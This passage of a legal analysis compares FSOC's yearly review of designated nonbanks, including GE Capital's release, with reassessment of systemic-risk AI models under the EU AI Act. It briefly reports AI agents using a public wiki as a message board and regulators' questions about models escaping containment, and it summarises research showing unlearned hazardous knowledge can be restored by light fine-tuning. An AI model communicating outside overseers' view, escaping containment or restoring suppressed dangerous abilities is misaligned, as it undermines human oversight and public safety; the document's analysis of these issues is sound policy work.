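2. The company can meet the Council's representatives to discuss the scope of the review and point to anything that has changed, such as a restructuring or a new regulation.
3. The Council looks for material changes since its last review, then considers whether all the changes since the designation are enough to end it.
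4. If the company contests the designation, the Council votes on whether to rescind it.
5. If the vote fails, the Council sends its main reasons to the company and its regulators and answers the company's most important arguments. If the vote succeeds, the Council announces the rescission and publishes its reasons.

The Council has promised a vote only to companies that contest their designation. If a company does not contest it, the Council can finish the review without voting, and the designation continues.

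A company can also ask about changes before it makes them. If it explains them in detail and early enough, the Council's representatives will try to tell it how far the changes would reduce the risks. This feedback can help a company decide whether to sell a division, but it does not bind the Council's voting members, who could keep the designation even if the company follows the advice.

### How a divided Council keeps a designation

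The Financial Stability Oversight Council applies the same legal standard and voting rule in a yearly review as in a first designation. Rescinding a designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, so the rule favors whatever status the company already has.

Suppose all ten voting seats are filled and every member votes according to whether the company meets the standard.

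| Members who think the company meets the standard | If the company is not yet designated | If the company is already designated |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more, including the chair | The Council designates it | It stays designated |
| Seven or more, but not the chair | It stays free | It stays designated |
| Four to six | It stays free | It stays designated |
| Three or fewer, including the chair | It stays free | It stays designated |
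| Three or fewer, but not the chair | It stays free | The Council releases it |

In the three middle rows, the same opinions about the same company lead to opposite results. Six of the ten members could think a designated company harmless and still be unable to release it. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the two-thirds requirement applies to all serving members. How to count the votes was disputed when the Council released AIG.

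The duty to rescind is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it arises only after two-thirds of the members, including the chair, have determined that the company no longer meets the standard. If only six members think so, the Council has no duty to act.

Under this rule, a company can go on paying for extra supervision long after most members have stopped believing it is a threat. The rule is defensible, because Congress wanted broad agreement before the Council imposed the status, and a similar requirement for removing it keeps a company from going on and off the list whenever one or two members change. If designations instead lapsed unless two-thirds renewed them each year, a new Treasury Secretary could end every designation by withholding one vote. Allowing a simple majority to rescind a designation would largely avoid both problems.

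### Looking for changes

The Council's reviews focus on material changes that have already taken effect, so a planned sale does not count until the company completes it. The changes can also come from outside the company, such as from its markets or regulators.

The Council adds up the changes since a company's designation, because comparing only with the previous year would miss slow progress. A company that cut its short-term borrowing by 10% a year might never show a striking change in any one review, but after five years it would have cut the total by 41%.

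The annual reevaluation has not dealt with the possibility that the original designation was wrong. Four trade groups raised this with Council staff in November 2014, according to SIFMA's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Nonbanks Designation Process Discussion* (2014), a letter from groups representing life insurers, fund managers and other financial companies. They complained that the Council could not reconsider the basis for its original decision because the review covered only material changes. They wanted the Council to ask whether the designation was reducing systemic risk and whether something else would work better, but not to start from scratch every year.

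This criticism still applies to the current guidance, under which the Council finally asks whether changes have "caused the company to cease meeting" the standard. That question assumes that the company once met it. If the Council misjudged a company and nothing has changed since, the company should be released under the statute, but a search for changes will not reveal the mistake. The court found flaws of this kind in MetLife's designation, and no change MetLife made to its business would have revealed them in a yearly review.

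The Council could reply that a company that has already had a hearing and a chance to sue should not be able to reargue every lost point each year. That is fair when the facts were clear at the time, but less convincing when the designation rested on a prediction about how customers and lenders would behave in a crisis, since several years of new data may show that the prediction was poor.

### How the procedure grew

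The 2012 rule entitled a company to submit written material, but it did not require the Council to meet the company or explain a decision to keep the designation. In the fall of 2014, Council staff asked 20 companies, trade groups, consumer advocates and other organizations for their views on the process. According to the January 2015 minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2015), they wanted a better explanation of the yearly reviews and more chances to take part, including meetings with the Council. In their letter, the trade groups also asked for a reply to every point a company raised, and for more precise reasons at the time of designation so that companies would know what to fix.

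On February 4, 2015, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2015) unanimously adopted supplemental procedures. For yearly reviews, they provided for a meeting with staff, a vote if the company contested its designation, and a written explanation if the Council kept it. They also gave each designated company an oral hearing before the Council once every five years. Some of these steps may already have been in use, since the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Changes to Nonbank Designations Process* (2015) described the vote as adopting some changes and formalizing some practices.

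The companies got much of what they wanted, with limits. They would normally meet with staff rather than the Council's voting members, and the Council did not promise to answer every point. According to a summary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, the Council promised to address "the material factors" a company raised. The 2023 guidance changed this to "the most material factors", which gives the Council a little more room to leave a difficult argument unanswered.

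The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also called for improvements. In *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, it concluded that the 2015 procedures would address one of its recommendations. It noted that the procedures covered yearly reviews, but the three improvements it listed all applied to companies the Council had not yet designated.

The Council withdrew the 2015 procedures when it adopted new guidance in December 2019. In its March 2026 proposal, it describes the review procedures as generally consistent with those in its 2019 and 2023 guidance. The Council had apparently not finalized the proposal by September 29, 2026, when it met and voted on its budget and past minutes, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which reproduces a Treasury announcement.

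The meeting, the reply and the five-yearly hearing have therefore lasted through several changes of policy. But they appear only in guidance, which the Council can replace to remove them. The yearly review, the notice, the 30 days and the two-thirds vote are more secure because they are in the statute or the regulation.

### Buyers and early reviews

A company cannot escape designation by moving its business into another nonbank. If a nonbank financial company directly or indirectly acquires a majority of a designated company's assets or liabilities, the Financial Stability Oversight Council treats the buyer as designated too.

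If a designated lender with $100 billion of assets sells $60 billion of them to one nonbank, the buyer inherits the designation. If it instead sells $20 billion to each of three unrelated nonbanks, none of them inherits it. This distinction seems sensible because splitting up the business usually reduces the damage that one company's failure could do. However, a buyer can still inherit the designation even if it is safer than the seller was, for example because it has much more capital.

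Such a buyer can ask for a review as soon as the deal closes. Any designated company can do the same after an extraordinary change that materially affects the Council's analysis, as GE Capital successfully did. The Council "may" consider the request but does not have to. If it refuses, the company has to wait only until the next yearly review.

### What the reviews led to

The Council generally does not publish the findings it sends to companies after a review, but the dates of the designations show how many yearly reviews the law required. The figures below are minimums, and for AIG and Prudential they may include the review that ended the company's designation.

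| Company | Time designated | Yearly reviews due by then |
|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | Just under three years | 2 |
| AIG | Four years and almost three months | 4 |
| Prudential | Five years and four weeks | 5 |
| MetLife | One year and three months, until the court ruling | 1 |

So at least 12 reviews came due. The Council released three companies, each after a major change. GE Capital had sold most of its financial business. By the time the Council released AIG and Prudential, a new administration had taken office and a new Treasury Secretary chaired the Council. No company is known to have won release by persuading the Council that it had been wrong when neither the company's business nor the Council had changed. Three releases are too few to show that this could never happen, but the voting rule and the focus on changes both make it unlikely.

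The reviews gave companies a yearly opportunity to argue against their designation and, from 2015, a written explanation if they lost. A company that knows which risks still concern the Council can decide whether to remove them or stay designated. The Council expects to rescind a designation once the company has addressed the risks the Council identified in writing, unless new ones have appeared.

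Outsiders benefit much less because they can read the Council's reasons for releasing a company but usually not its reasons for keeping one designated, unless the company publishes them. A nonbank trying to avoid designation therefore cannot learn much from reviews that left its competitors designated.

The five-yearly hearing has had little opportunity to affect a designation. Only Prudential stayed designated for five years, and the Council released it four weeks later. Since then there has been no designation to review.

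### Bills to change the review

The most ambitious attempt to strengthen the yearly review was H.R. 4061, a bill that a House committee approved in the 2017–2018 Congress. The House Rules Committee's text of the bill, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2017* (2018), would have let a company meet the Council itself every year and required a specific written response to the company's material arguments. Every five years, the company could have demanded a full reevaluation, including a vote, and appeared before the members. Companies that the Council had already designated could also have required it to explain why it designated them, which would have partly met the trade groups' complaint.

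The bill would also have let a company submit a plan to change its business. The Council would have considered whether the company would still meet the standard for designation after carrying out the plan, and the company could have revised the plan after talking to the Council. This would have made restructuring less risky, but it would not have guaranteed an end to the designation. The Council would have needed a two-thirds vote, including the chair, to approve the plan, and another to rescind the designation once the company had carried it out. A new chair who took office between the votes could have blocked the rescission, even if the company had sold half its business as agreed.

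H.R. 4061 did not become law. In July 2025, section 113(d) still required only a yearly reevaluation and a two-thirds vote to rescind.

The current bill, H.R. 3682, would not change that section. In the version reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2026), the Council could not vote to propose a designation until it had determined that other measures would be impracticable or insufficient. Those measures include action by the company's regulator and a written plan from the company.

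The bill has support from both parties. Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga sponsored it, and a House committee approved it 47 to 4, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FSOC Improvement Act* (2026). The House passed it by voice vote on February 9, 2026, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Bipartisan FSOC Reform Bill* (2026). Two days later it went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025*.

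If the bill passes, a company could avoid designation by presenting a convincing plan, even before carrying it out. A company already designated would have to make the same changes first and then win a two-thirds vote to end its designation. Industry groups have little reason to object to this difference while no companies are designated. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the fund industry's trade body, welcomes a "pre-designation off-ramp" and urges the Senate to pass the bill, but does not mention the yearly review.

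## Asking the EU to reassess a designated AI model

Unlike FSOC, the European Commission does not have to review its designations every year. The provider of an AI model has to request a review under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, and the Commission can decline. Many providers cannot request one, because that provision does not cover models that acquired their status through the compute presumption.

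### What the provider can ask for

Suppose a provider trains a second hypothetical model, Kestrel, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, but Kestrel can work unsupervised for hours with a wide range of software tools. On March 5, 2027, the Commission designates it under Article 52(4), using the Annex XIII criteria. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

The provider can request a reassessment six months after the designation decision at the earliest. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, this period starts on the next working day, here March 8, so the provider has to wait until early September. The European Commission's consolidated text requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". Neither the Act nor the guidelines defines these words. A general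 assurance that Kestrel has caused no trouble would presumably fail, since it is neither detailed nor tied to any criterion in Annex XIII. A fall in registered business users from 15,000 to 6,000 would be a much better reason.

The provider could also remove some of Kestrel's tools and cite the change, because access to tools is one of the criteria. The guidelines reject safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal but do not address them in a reassessment. The Commission might reasonably worry that the provider would restore the tools once the designation ended. The guidelines require a new notification when the facts behind an accepted rebuttal change, but they have no such rule for a successful reassessment. The Commission would have to notice that the tools had been restored and designate Kestrel again.

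Under Article 52(5), the Commission "shall take the request into account and may decide to reassess", so it must consider the request but need not reassess the model. The article sets no deadline for an answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

If the Commission reassesses Kestrel and decides on December 10, 2027 to keep the designation, the provider has to wait until June 2028 to ask again. This second wait applies only after a reassessment. If the Commission declines to reassess, the provider could, on a literal reading, send another request the next day. It could repeat its earlier reasons, because they need only have arisen since the original designation. The Commission would probably not welcome this, but repeating reasons would let a provider combine earlier small changes with later ones.

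### New facts and old mistakes

Suppose the Commission counted 12,000 business users when it designated Kestrel in March. In July, the provider discovers that its records listed many customers twice and that the true figure was 7,000. Although the discovery is new, the mistake existed before the designation, so the mistake is hard to call a reason that has "arisen since the designation decision".

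The ordinary remedy for a mistaken EU decision is an action for annulment. Under the EU treaties, a company has two months from notification to bring one, plus ten days for distance. The deadline for Kestrel's provider passed in May, so in July it can no longer sue, and the mistake is probably too old for a reassessment. The Commission could still correct an obvious error, since EU institutions can generally withdraw their own unlawful decisions within a reasonable time, but the provider would depend on its goodwill.

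New test results are harder to classify. If an outside laboratory shows in August that Kestrel handles long tasks much worse than the Commission believed, the evidence is new, but it describes a weakness the model already had when it was designated. It seems better to admit such results, although a strict reader would exclude them because otherwise a provider could use every new benchmark to reargue the original decision. Methods for testing AI models are still improving, and a designation based on a bad measurement should not stand just because the error was there from the start.

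The Digital Markets Act mostly avoids this problem, because the Commission can reconsider a gatekeeper's designation because of faulty information as well as changed facts. The Commission has kept both grounds for itself when it acts against AI providers, and can reverse an accepted rebuttal on either one. Under Article 6 of its procedural regulation, it can also reopen closed fine proceedings if the information was wrong or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. This asymmetry is partly fair, because providers supply most of the information and should not benefit from their own errors. But that does not justify holding a provider to an error made by the Commission or its experts.

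### The models left out

Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", so it does not cover Heron, the hypothetical model with twice the threshold compute. The Act gives Heron's provider no express opportunity to contest the model's status after the notification.

Paragraph 47 of the European Commission's guidelines repeats this limit. The reassessment procedure also excludes the designations described in paragraph 45, which apply when a provider failed to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities. That exclusion is easier to defend because the provider broke the rules and may face a fine, and its extra duties apply from the moment its model met the condition, not from the date of the decision.

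Excluding Heron from reassessment produces stranger results. Heron's provider cannot request a reassessment even if no official has ever examined the model, while Kestrel's provider can request one after officials have already examined Kestrel individually. Heron's provider would have gained this right if the Commission had accepted its rebuttal and later designated the model under Annex XIII, but a provider whose rebuttal is rejected does not get it.

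*CHAPTER V*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces a recital of the Act that describes requests from a provider whose model "has been designated" and does not mention paragraph 4. Heron's provider would have only a weak argument that this omission shows lawmakers intended a wider right, because the recital still refers to designation and EU courts do not let a recital override the clear wording of an article.

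Lawmakers may have expected that raising the compute threshold would end the designation of older models, which would make individual reviews less important. Or they may have overlooked the problem.

### What Heron's provider could try

Suppose tests a year after the notification show that Heron is far behind the best models. A second notification would not help, because the duty to notify arises when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, and the guidelines provide for a repeat notification only after an accepted rebuttal. Fine-tuning Heron would not help either, because the Commission would still treat it as the same model.

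A request under general EU administrative law looks more promising. EU courts have long held that substantial new facts can justify asking an institution to re-examine a decision that has become final. If the Commission rejected Heron's rebuttal on the basis of a forecast, test results are arguably such a fact. The Commission could reply that lawmakers created a reassessment procedure and chose not to extend it to models like Heron. This objection is serious, but accepting it would make the presumption almost impossible to remove after the notification period.

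A provider that never contested the presumption is in a worse position, because there is no decision to re-examine. It can still write to the Commission, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to an answer, but that answer could be that the Act provides no procedure for its request. A provider with reasonable doubts about its model's status should therefore probably file arguments with the notification even if it expects to lose, since a rejection would give it a decision it can challenge or seek to reopen.

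The Commission could also end Heron's systemic-risk status by raising the compute threshold above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as long as it did not then designate the model individually. But the threshold applies to every provider, and one company has no practical way to force a change.

A direct court challenge would work best against a recent rejection, if filed within the two-month limit. If the Commission ignores a later request, the provider can formally call on it to act, wait two months, and then sue over its failure to respond within the following two months. This procedure mainly forces the Commission to take a position. If it refuses the request, that case ends, and the provider would have to challenge the refusal by showing that the Commission had some duty to reopen the matter.

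The riskiest option would be for the provider to stop complying and argue that Heron's status ended automatically once the model fell behind the most advanced ones. The compute presumption would still count against that argument. If the Commission opened proceedings for a fine, the provider would at least receive the hearing and access to the file that the procedural regulation guarantees, but it would be risking a heavy fine to get them.

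The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on any of these arguments under the AI Act. For a provider whose rebuttal failed, the request based on new facts seems the best of them, mainly because the provider can make it with few resources and without breaking any rules.

### How this differs from the American review

| | FSOC's yearly review | Reassessment under Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Council | The provider |
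| Earliest review | Within a year of designation | Six months after designation, if the Commission agrees |
| What counts | Material changes since designation | New reasons since designation, judged under Annex XIII |
| Whether the regulator can decline | No | Yes |
| Reasons for keeping the status | The Council sends its main reasons if the company contests the designation | The EU's general duty to give reasons applies; the guidelines add no specific promise |
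| If nobody acts | FSOC breaches its duty, and the designation continues | The designation continues |

In theory, a provider could obtain reviews more often than an American company designated by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), and the Commission can end a model's designation without the two-thirds vote that FSOC needs. The EU procedure may therefore work better for a provider that has strong evidence, if the Commission is willing to act on it.

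Reassessment on request works much worse when the Commission is busy or the provider does not ask. An AI model can then stay designated for years without anyone checking whether the reasons for its designation still hold. The provider also has to find and document the changes before it knows whether the Commission will consider them. Requiring the Commission to review each designation every year or two, and allowing the provider to submit evidence, would fix most of these problems. The requirement should also cover models like Heron, since their providers need a later review at least as much.

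### Where things stood in December 2026

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a list. It also had not publicly named the providers that had notified it of a model.

The AI Office nevertheless seems to have a working idea of which providers are covered. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and added questions about the Article 55 duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests. Most had not already been talking informally with the Office.

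Companies' conduct offers some clues about which of them have notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to systemic-risk models, so OpenAI presumably accepts that it has at least one. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, which is written for providers of systemic-risk models, and Meta did not sign. Whether a company signed is weak evidence about notifications, because a company can sign before it has a model that qualifies, and Meta owes the duties for any qualifying model even though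 it has not signed.

Without the list, a provider that wants to contest its status cannot see which models the Commission has included, so it cannot compare its own with the weakest of them. It may not even know that the Commission has ended the designation of a similar model.

No individual designation, reassessment, or accepted or rejected rebuttal appears to be public. Providers file rebuttals confidentially, so some may well exist. The scientific panel, which can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a qualified alert, began work only after its appointment in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel contributing questions to information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping containment, but mentions no qualified alert. Article 52(5) gives the panel no role in a reassessment,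 though the Commission could presumably ask for its advice.

The Commission's procedural regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation contains no procedure for handling a reassessment request, but a few of its general provisions would still help. For example, a provider can ask for more time before a deadline set by the Commission expires.

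The rules on evaluations could also help, because they let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access the provider's employees have. Such an evaluation would give the Commission better evidence about Kestrel than the provider's own tests, but the provider cannot insist on one under Article 52(5).

How often the Commission agrees to reassess may depend on staffing. As enforcement began, the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission had proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Under that approach, a request about a weaker model would have low priority, even though granting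 it would leave the office with one fewer model to supervise.

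## How GE Capital restructured its way out of designation

A provider that asks the Commission to reassess its model has no public precedent to follow, but a designated financial company in the United States can look at GE Capital, the first company that FSOC released from designation. GE Capital knew why FSOC considered it dangerous, eliminated most of those reasons in under three years and then asked to be released.

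### From designation to release

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding General Electric Capital Corporation, Inc* (2013) records a 9–0 vote for designation on July 8, 2013. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission recused herself. GE Capital was then financing 57 million American consumers and more than 243,000 commercial customers.

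In early 2015, GE Capital began meeting the Council's staff to discuss how planned changes might reduce its risks. On April 10, its parent, GE, announced that it would sell most of GE Capital over the next two years and keep only the lending connected to GE's industrial products. GE (2015) listed ending the designation among the plan's aims. GE expected the plan to cost about $16 billion after tax in the first quarter alone, although $12 billion of that was not cash.

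The Federal Reserve adjusted its rules to the plan. In *Draft final order to apply enhanced prudential standards to General Electric Capital*, a memo to his fellow governors, Tarullo (2015) cited the announced sales, their timetable and the progress so far. The Fed then postponed some requirements until January 1, 2018. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *De-Designation of GE Capital is a Milestone for FSOC* likened this to a suspended designation. The Council released GE Capital 18 months before those requirements were due to take effect, so the company never had to meet them.

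The Council opened its third annual review of GE Capital on March 18, 2016. The company filed its request for release on March 31, the day after a court struck down MetLife's designation. A source close to the company told American Banker that the timing was a coincidence, which is plausible because such a filing would take more than a day to prepare. Staff met with the company in April and asked further questions in May and June.

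The Council voted on June 28 to rescind the designation. The vote was unanimous, with one member recused, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016). No member had opposed the original designation either, so the case never tested the two-thirds rule that lets a minority keep a company designated.

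### How the company answered each concern

The Council's biggest worry in 2013 was commercial paper, short-term debt that companies usually repay by selling more of it. GE Capital was the largest issuer in the United States, and money market funds, which many investors treat almost like bank accounts, held much of its paper. If GE Capital defaulted, some funds might "break the buck", meaning their shares would fall below the usual $1. Frightened investors could then withdraw from other funds, which would stop buying paper from banks, so even a bank that had never lent to GE Capital could lose its funding.

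The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) published its reasons for releasing GE Capital. The table matches those reasons to the Council's earlier concerns. The earlier figures are mostly from the end of 2012, and the later ones are mostly from the end of 2015, adjusted for deals completed by April 2016.

| Concern in 2013 | Position at release |
|---|---|
| $43 billion of commercial paper, 3.3% of the US market | $5 billion, less than 0.1% of the market |
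| Money market funds held large amounts of the paper | No money market fund held any |
| $98 billion of short-term funding that could dry up and force quick sales | $14 billion |
| $277 billion of loans and leases, in a portfolio resembling those of the largest banks | $72 billion, more of it in fields where large banks are less active |
| Credit lines of about $49 billion from 54 financial institutions | One line of about $42 billion from GE, which had its own lines with 44 institutions |
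| A leading lender to US consumers and mid-sized businesses | No US consumer lending and much less lending to mid-sized businesses |
| A complex company that would be hard to wind up in bankruptcy | Fewer legal entities and a clearer split between US and foreign operations, but still complex |

Most of the change came from selling businesses. GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion of assets, the largest being Synchrony Financial, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets. GE Capital's total assets fell from $549 billion to $265 billion.

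The company also became much less likely to need a fire sale. At the end of 2012, it had $57 billion of cash and other highly liquid assets, and about $142 billion of short-term funding and long-term debt due within a year. By the time its designation ended, it had $77 billion of these assets and about $57 billion of this debt.

GE also guaranteed or took over nearly all of GE Capital's remaining debt, so lenders would lose money only if GE itself could not pay. This put a stronger company behind the debt without reducing it, and the Council gave the support considerable weight.

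### What remained

The Council ended GE Capital's designation even though some risks remained. The company was still a leader in aircraft leasing, one of the businesses that had concerned the Council in 2013. It also operated in many countries, and a quick sale of its remaining loans and leases could have pushed prices down. If it drew on its credit line from GE, GE might have had to borrow from the same large banks that used to lend to GE Capital directly.

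The large cash reserve was also a less persuasive argument than its size suggested, because under the legal standard the Council considers what would happen if the company were already in serious distress, and by then it might have spent the cash. The Council acknowledged this but still thought the reserve made a forced sale less likely.

It gave no figure for how small or simple a company has to be. GE Capital had cut its assets by 52% and, according to GE (2016), had completed more than 80% of its planned reductions when it applied.

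### Whether designation caused the sale

GE gave four business reasons for selling. It said that large finance companies that borrow from markets instead of taking deposits had become less profitable, some of GE Capital's businesses were worth more to other owners, buyers were paying good prices, and it wanted its lending to support its industrial products. The Financial Times reported that GE Capital's return on equity in 2014 was 8.6%, below GE's cost of capital. By GE's measure of net investment, GE Capital had already shrunk from $538 billion in 2008 to $363 billion at the end of 2014, a decline that began well before the designation.

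GE authorized up to $50 billion of share buybacks along with the plan. The Week's *The demise of GE Capital* named these payouts to shareholders and tax considerations as motives, alongside the wish to escape designation.

But the business reasons were partly about regulation. The Financial Times noted that capital requirements were already holding down GE Capital's returns and that tougher Federal Reserve rules could reduce them further. In a letter to shareholders quoted by the ABF Journal, GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, tied the unit's eventual size to "competitiveness, returns and the impact of regulation on the entire company". The analyst Karen Petrou said in American Banker's *With GE Capital Wind-Down, Regulators Notch a Big Win* that staying designated would have been "very expensive".

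The Fed supervised GE Capital even before the designation, because the company owned savings institutions. It ended that supervision in December 2015, after GE had parted with Synchrony. Without the designation, leaving banking would have been enough to end Fed supervision, but the designation was a separate reason for it, so GE Capital also had to shrink until the Council was satisfied.

Commercial strategy still seems to have mattered a great deal in GE's choice of which businesses to keep. GE kept aircraft leasing, despite the Council's concern, because it complemented the company's jet engine business. It sold the leasing business in 2021, after the designation had ended. GE would probably have shrunk its finance arm anyway, but designation gave it good reason to shrink it faster and further.

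### What supporters and critics made of it

Supporters of the Dodd-Frank Act presented the release as proof that the system worked. Dennis Kelleher argued in Better Markets' *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016) that the Council had shown it was interested only in real threats, and he urged it to designate more companies. Sherrod Brown and Maxine Waters, both Democrats in Congress, said companies had a clear choice between accepting stricter oversight and becoming less dangerous.

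In *Regulation by Threat*, the law professors Schwarcz and Zaring use GE Capital to support their argument that the Council cannot identify every dangerous company precisely, so designation is valuable mainly because it frightens companies away from risky strategies. On this view, vague criteria are useful because a company that knew the exact threshold could take risks right up to it. GE Capital is good evidence that designation can change a company's behavior, but weaker evidence that vague criteria help. The company had a written explanation of the Council's concerns and could discuss its plans with staff, which presumably made the restructuring much easier to design.

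In *Legislators Boast That Shrinking Size of GE Capital Proves Dodd-Frank*, the lawyer Steven Lofchie complained that Brown and Waters ignored the jobs lost at GE Capital and the growing concentration of the financial industry. He pointed out that the number of US commercial banks had fallen from 6,829 to 5,289 since 2009. The job losses are a fair point, but the fall in the number of banks is weak evidence about GE Capital, and much of that fall may have other causes.

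A better objection is that some of the risk may have moved. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought designation had had some success, particularly in reducing short-term funding, but warned that some buyers might be outside federal regulation. For example, GE agreed to sell most of its real estate assets to funds managed by Blackstone, an investment firm, though Wells Fargo, a large and closely supervised bank, took some of the loans. Splitting up the assets probably made the system safer, but by less than the $272 billion of sales might suggest.

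### The insurance losses

GE Capital also kept about $36 billion of assets connected to old American insurance policies, which it had stopped selling but still had to pay claims on. The Council's published explanation barely discusses this business. It mentions that the insurance business held many of GE Capital's corporate bonds and that Kansas supervised its US insurance operations.

In January 2018, a year and a half after the release, GE announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion because claims, largely for long-term care, would cost more than expected. It planned to add about $15 billion to the insurers' reserves over seven years.

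The loss was huge, but it does not show that the Council was wrong to release the company. The Council had to judge whether distress at GE Capital would spread, and the losses fell mainly on GE and its shareholders without causing a wider panic. Insurance claims of this kind come due over decades, while holders of commercial paper can refuse to renew their loans within weeks. If GE Capital had still relied on $43 billion of commercial paper, the same announcement could have been far more dangerous.

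The losses do expose a weakness in how the Council reviewed the company. A review focused on changes since the designation can easily miss an old, unchanged block of insurance policies. The Council had also reasoned that GE's guarantee would protect lenders unless GE got into trouble at the same time. By 2018, GE's industrial business was struggling, so the guarantee was worth less just when GE Capital's losses emerged. GE met its debts, but the two companies were more closely connected than the Council's reasoning suggested.

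### Withdrawing a hosted model

An AI provider cannot sell off the dangerous half of a model. If it sold the whole model to another company, the danger would move with it. The closest equivalent to GE's restructuring is to withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on servers the provider controls. This can work even better than a sale, because GE's loans continued under new owners, whereas nobody can use a hosted model once its provider has shut it down. (A provider cannot recall copies that the public has already downloaded.)

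Providers also lose little by withdrawing an old model, and they regularly retire hosted models when they have newer ones to sell. A company would lose far more by withdrawing its best current model.

EU law does not specify when withdrawal ends the duties. They apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which includes the time it is on the market and in use, according to paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines define when the lifecycle starts but not when it ends. The sensible reading is that it ends when nobody develops, supplies or uses the model any more.

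Closing public access may not be enough. The provider of Kestrel, the hypothetical model that the Commission designated by decision, might stop selling access but keep using the model to process customers' insurance claims. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The provider would also have to deal with any copies installed on customers' own computers.

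A stored copy is harder to classify. It harms nobody while unused, but someone could steal it, and the duty to protect the model against cyberattack can cover its whole lifecycle. Deleting the parameters would settle the question, but investigators may later need the model to understand an incident, so it would be unfortunate if the rules pushed providers to delete it. The Commission could instead accept a secure archive on condition that the provider notifies it before using the model again.

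A provider might also withdraw a model only from the EU. The guidelines let a developer avoid being treated as the provider if it has clearly excluded the EU market, but they describe a model first supplied elsewhere and do not address one that has already been on sale in the EU.

Full withdrawal would give Kestrel's provider a strong new reason to request a reassessment after six months. The provider of Heron, the hypothetical model with twice the threshold compute, has no right to request one. It would have to argue that the model's lifecycle is over and that its duties have therefore ended. The Commission would have good reason to agree, since it can ask a provider to recall a dangerous model from the market.

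### Narrowing access or uses

A provider can also keep a model running but offer it to fewer customers, remove its tools or prohibit some uses. This resembles GE Capital's exit from consumer lending but is much easier to undo, since a provider can restore a tool in minutes and GE could not have quickly taken back Synchrony.

Such changes could support a reassessment of Kestrel, but they would help Heron much less because safeguards do not rebut the presumption. FSOC was more generous to GE Capital in giving weight to its parent's guarantee. That guarantee worked rather like a safeguard, since the debt remained and the protection depended on GE staying financially healthy.

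The Commission could reasonably give more credit for changes that are hard to reverse. Permanently closing a service would count for more than changing its terms of use, and a provider that wanted credit for removing a tool could agree to notify the Commission before restoring it.

### Removing capabilities

The most ambitious option is to make the model itself less capable. "Unlearning" is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

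Several experiments suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. The same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities that a leading unlearning method had suppressed.

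Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer than unlearning it afterward. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. These models were far smaller than Heron, and newer unlearning methods may do better than those tested in 2024. A provider that relies on unlearning should therefore try to restore the knowledge in its own model and report how much effort that took.

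Unlearning may be more dependable in a hosted model because outsiders cannot retrain it without the provider's permission. But the provider is then relying partly on access controls, which are a safeguard, and anyone who stole the parameters could get around them.

Heron would still count as the same model under EU law after unlearning. Under the guidelines, its training compute also includes any computation that directly contributes to changing its parameters, so even a training run that removed an ability would take Heron further above the threshold.

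The provider could still argue that Heron's capabilities had changed, if it found a procedure for making that argument. The guidelines exempt some providers of older models from having to attempt unlearning, but they do not explain whether unlearning counts as a safeguard or as a loss of capability. The best test is probably how hard the knowledge is to restore. If determined experts cannot restore it at reasonable cost, the model has lost it for practical purposes, but if ten examples are enough to bring it back, the provider has only added another safeguard.

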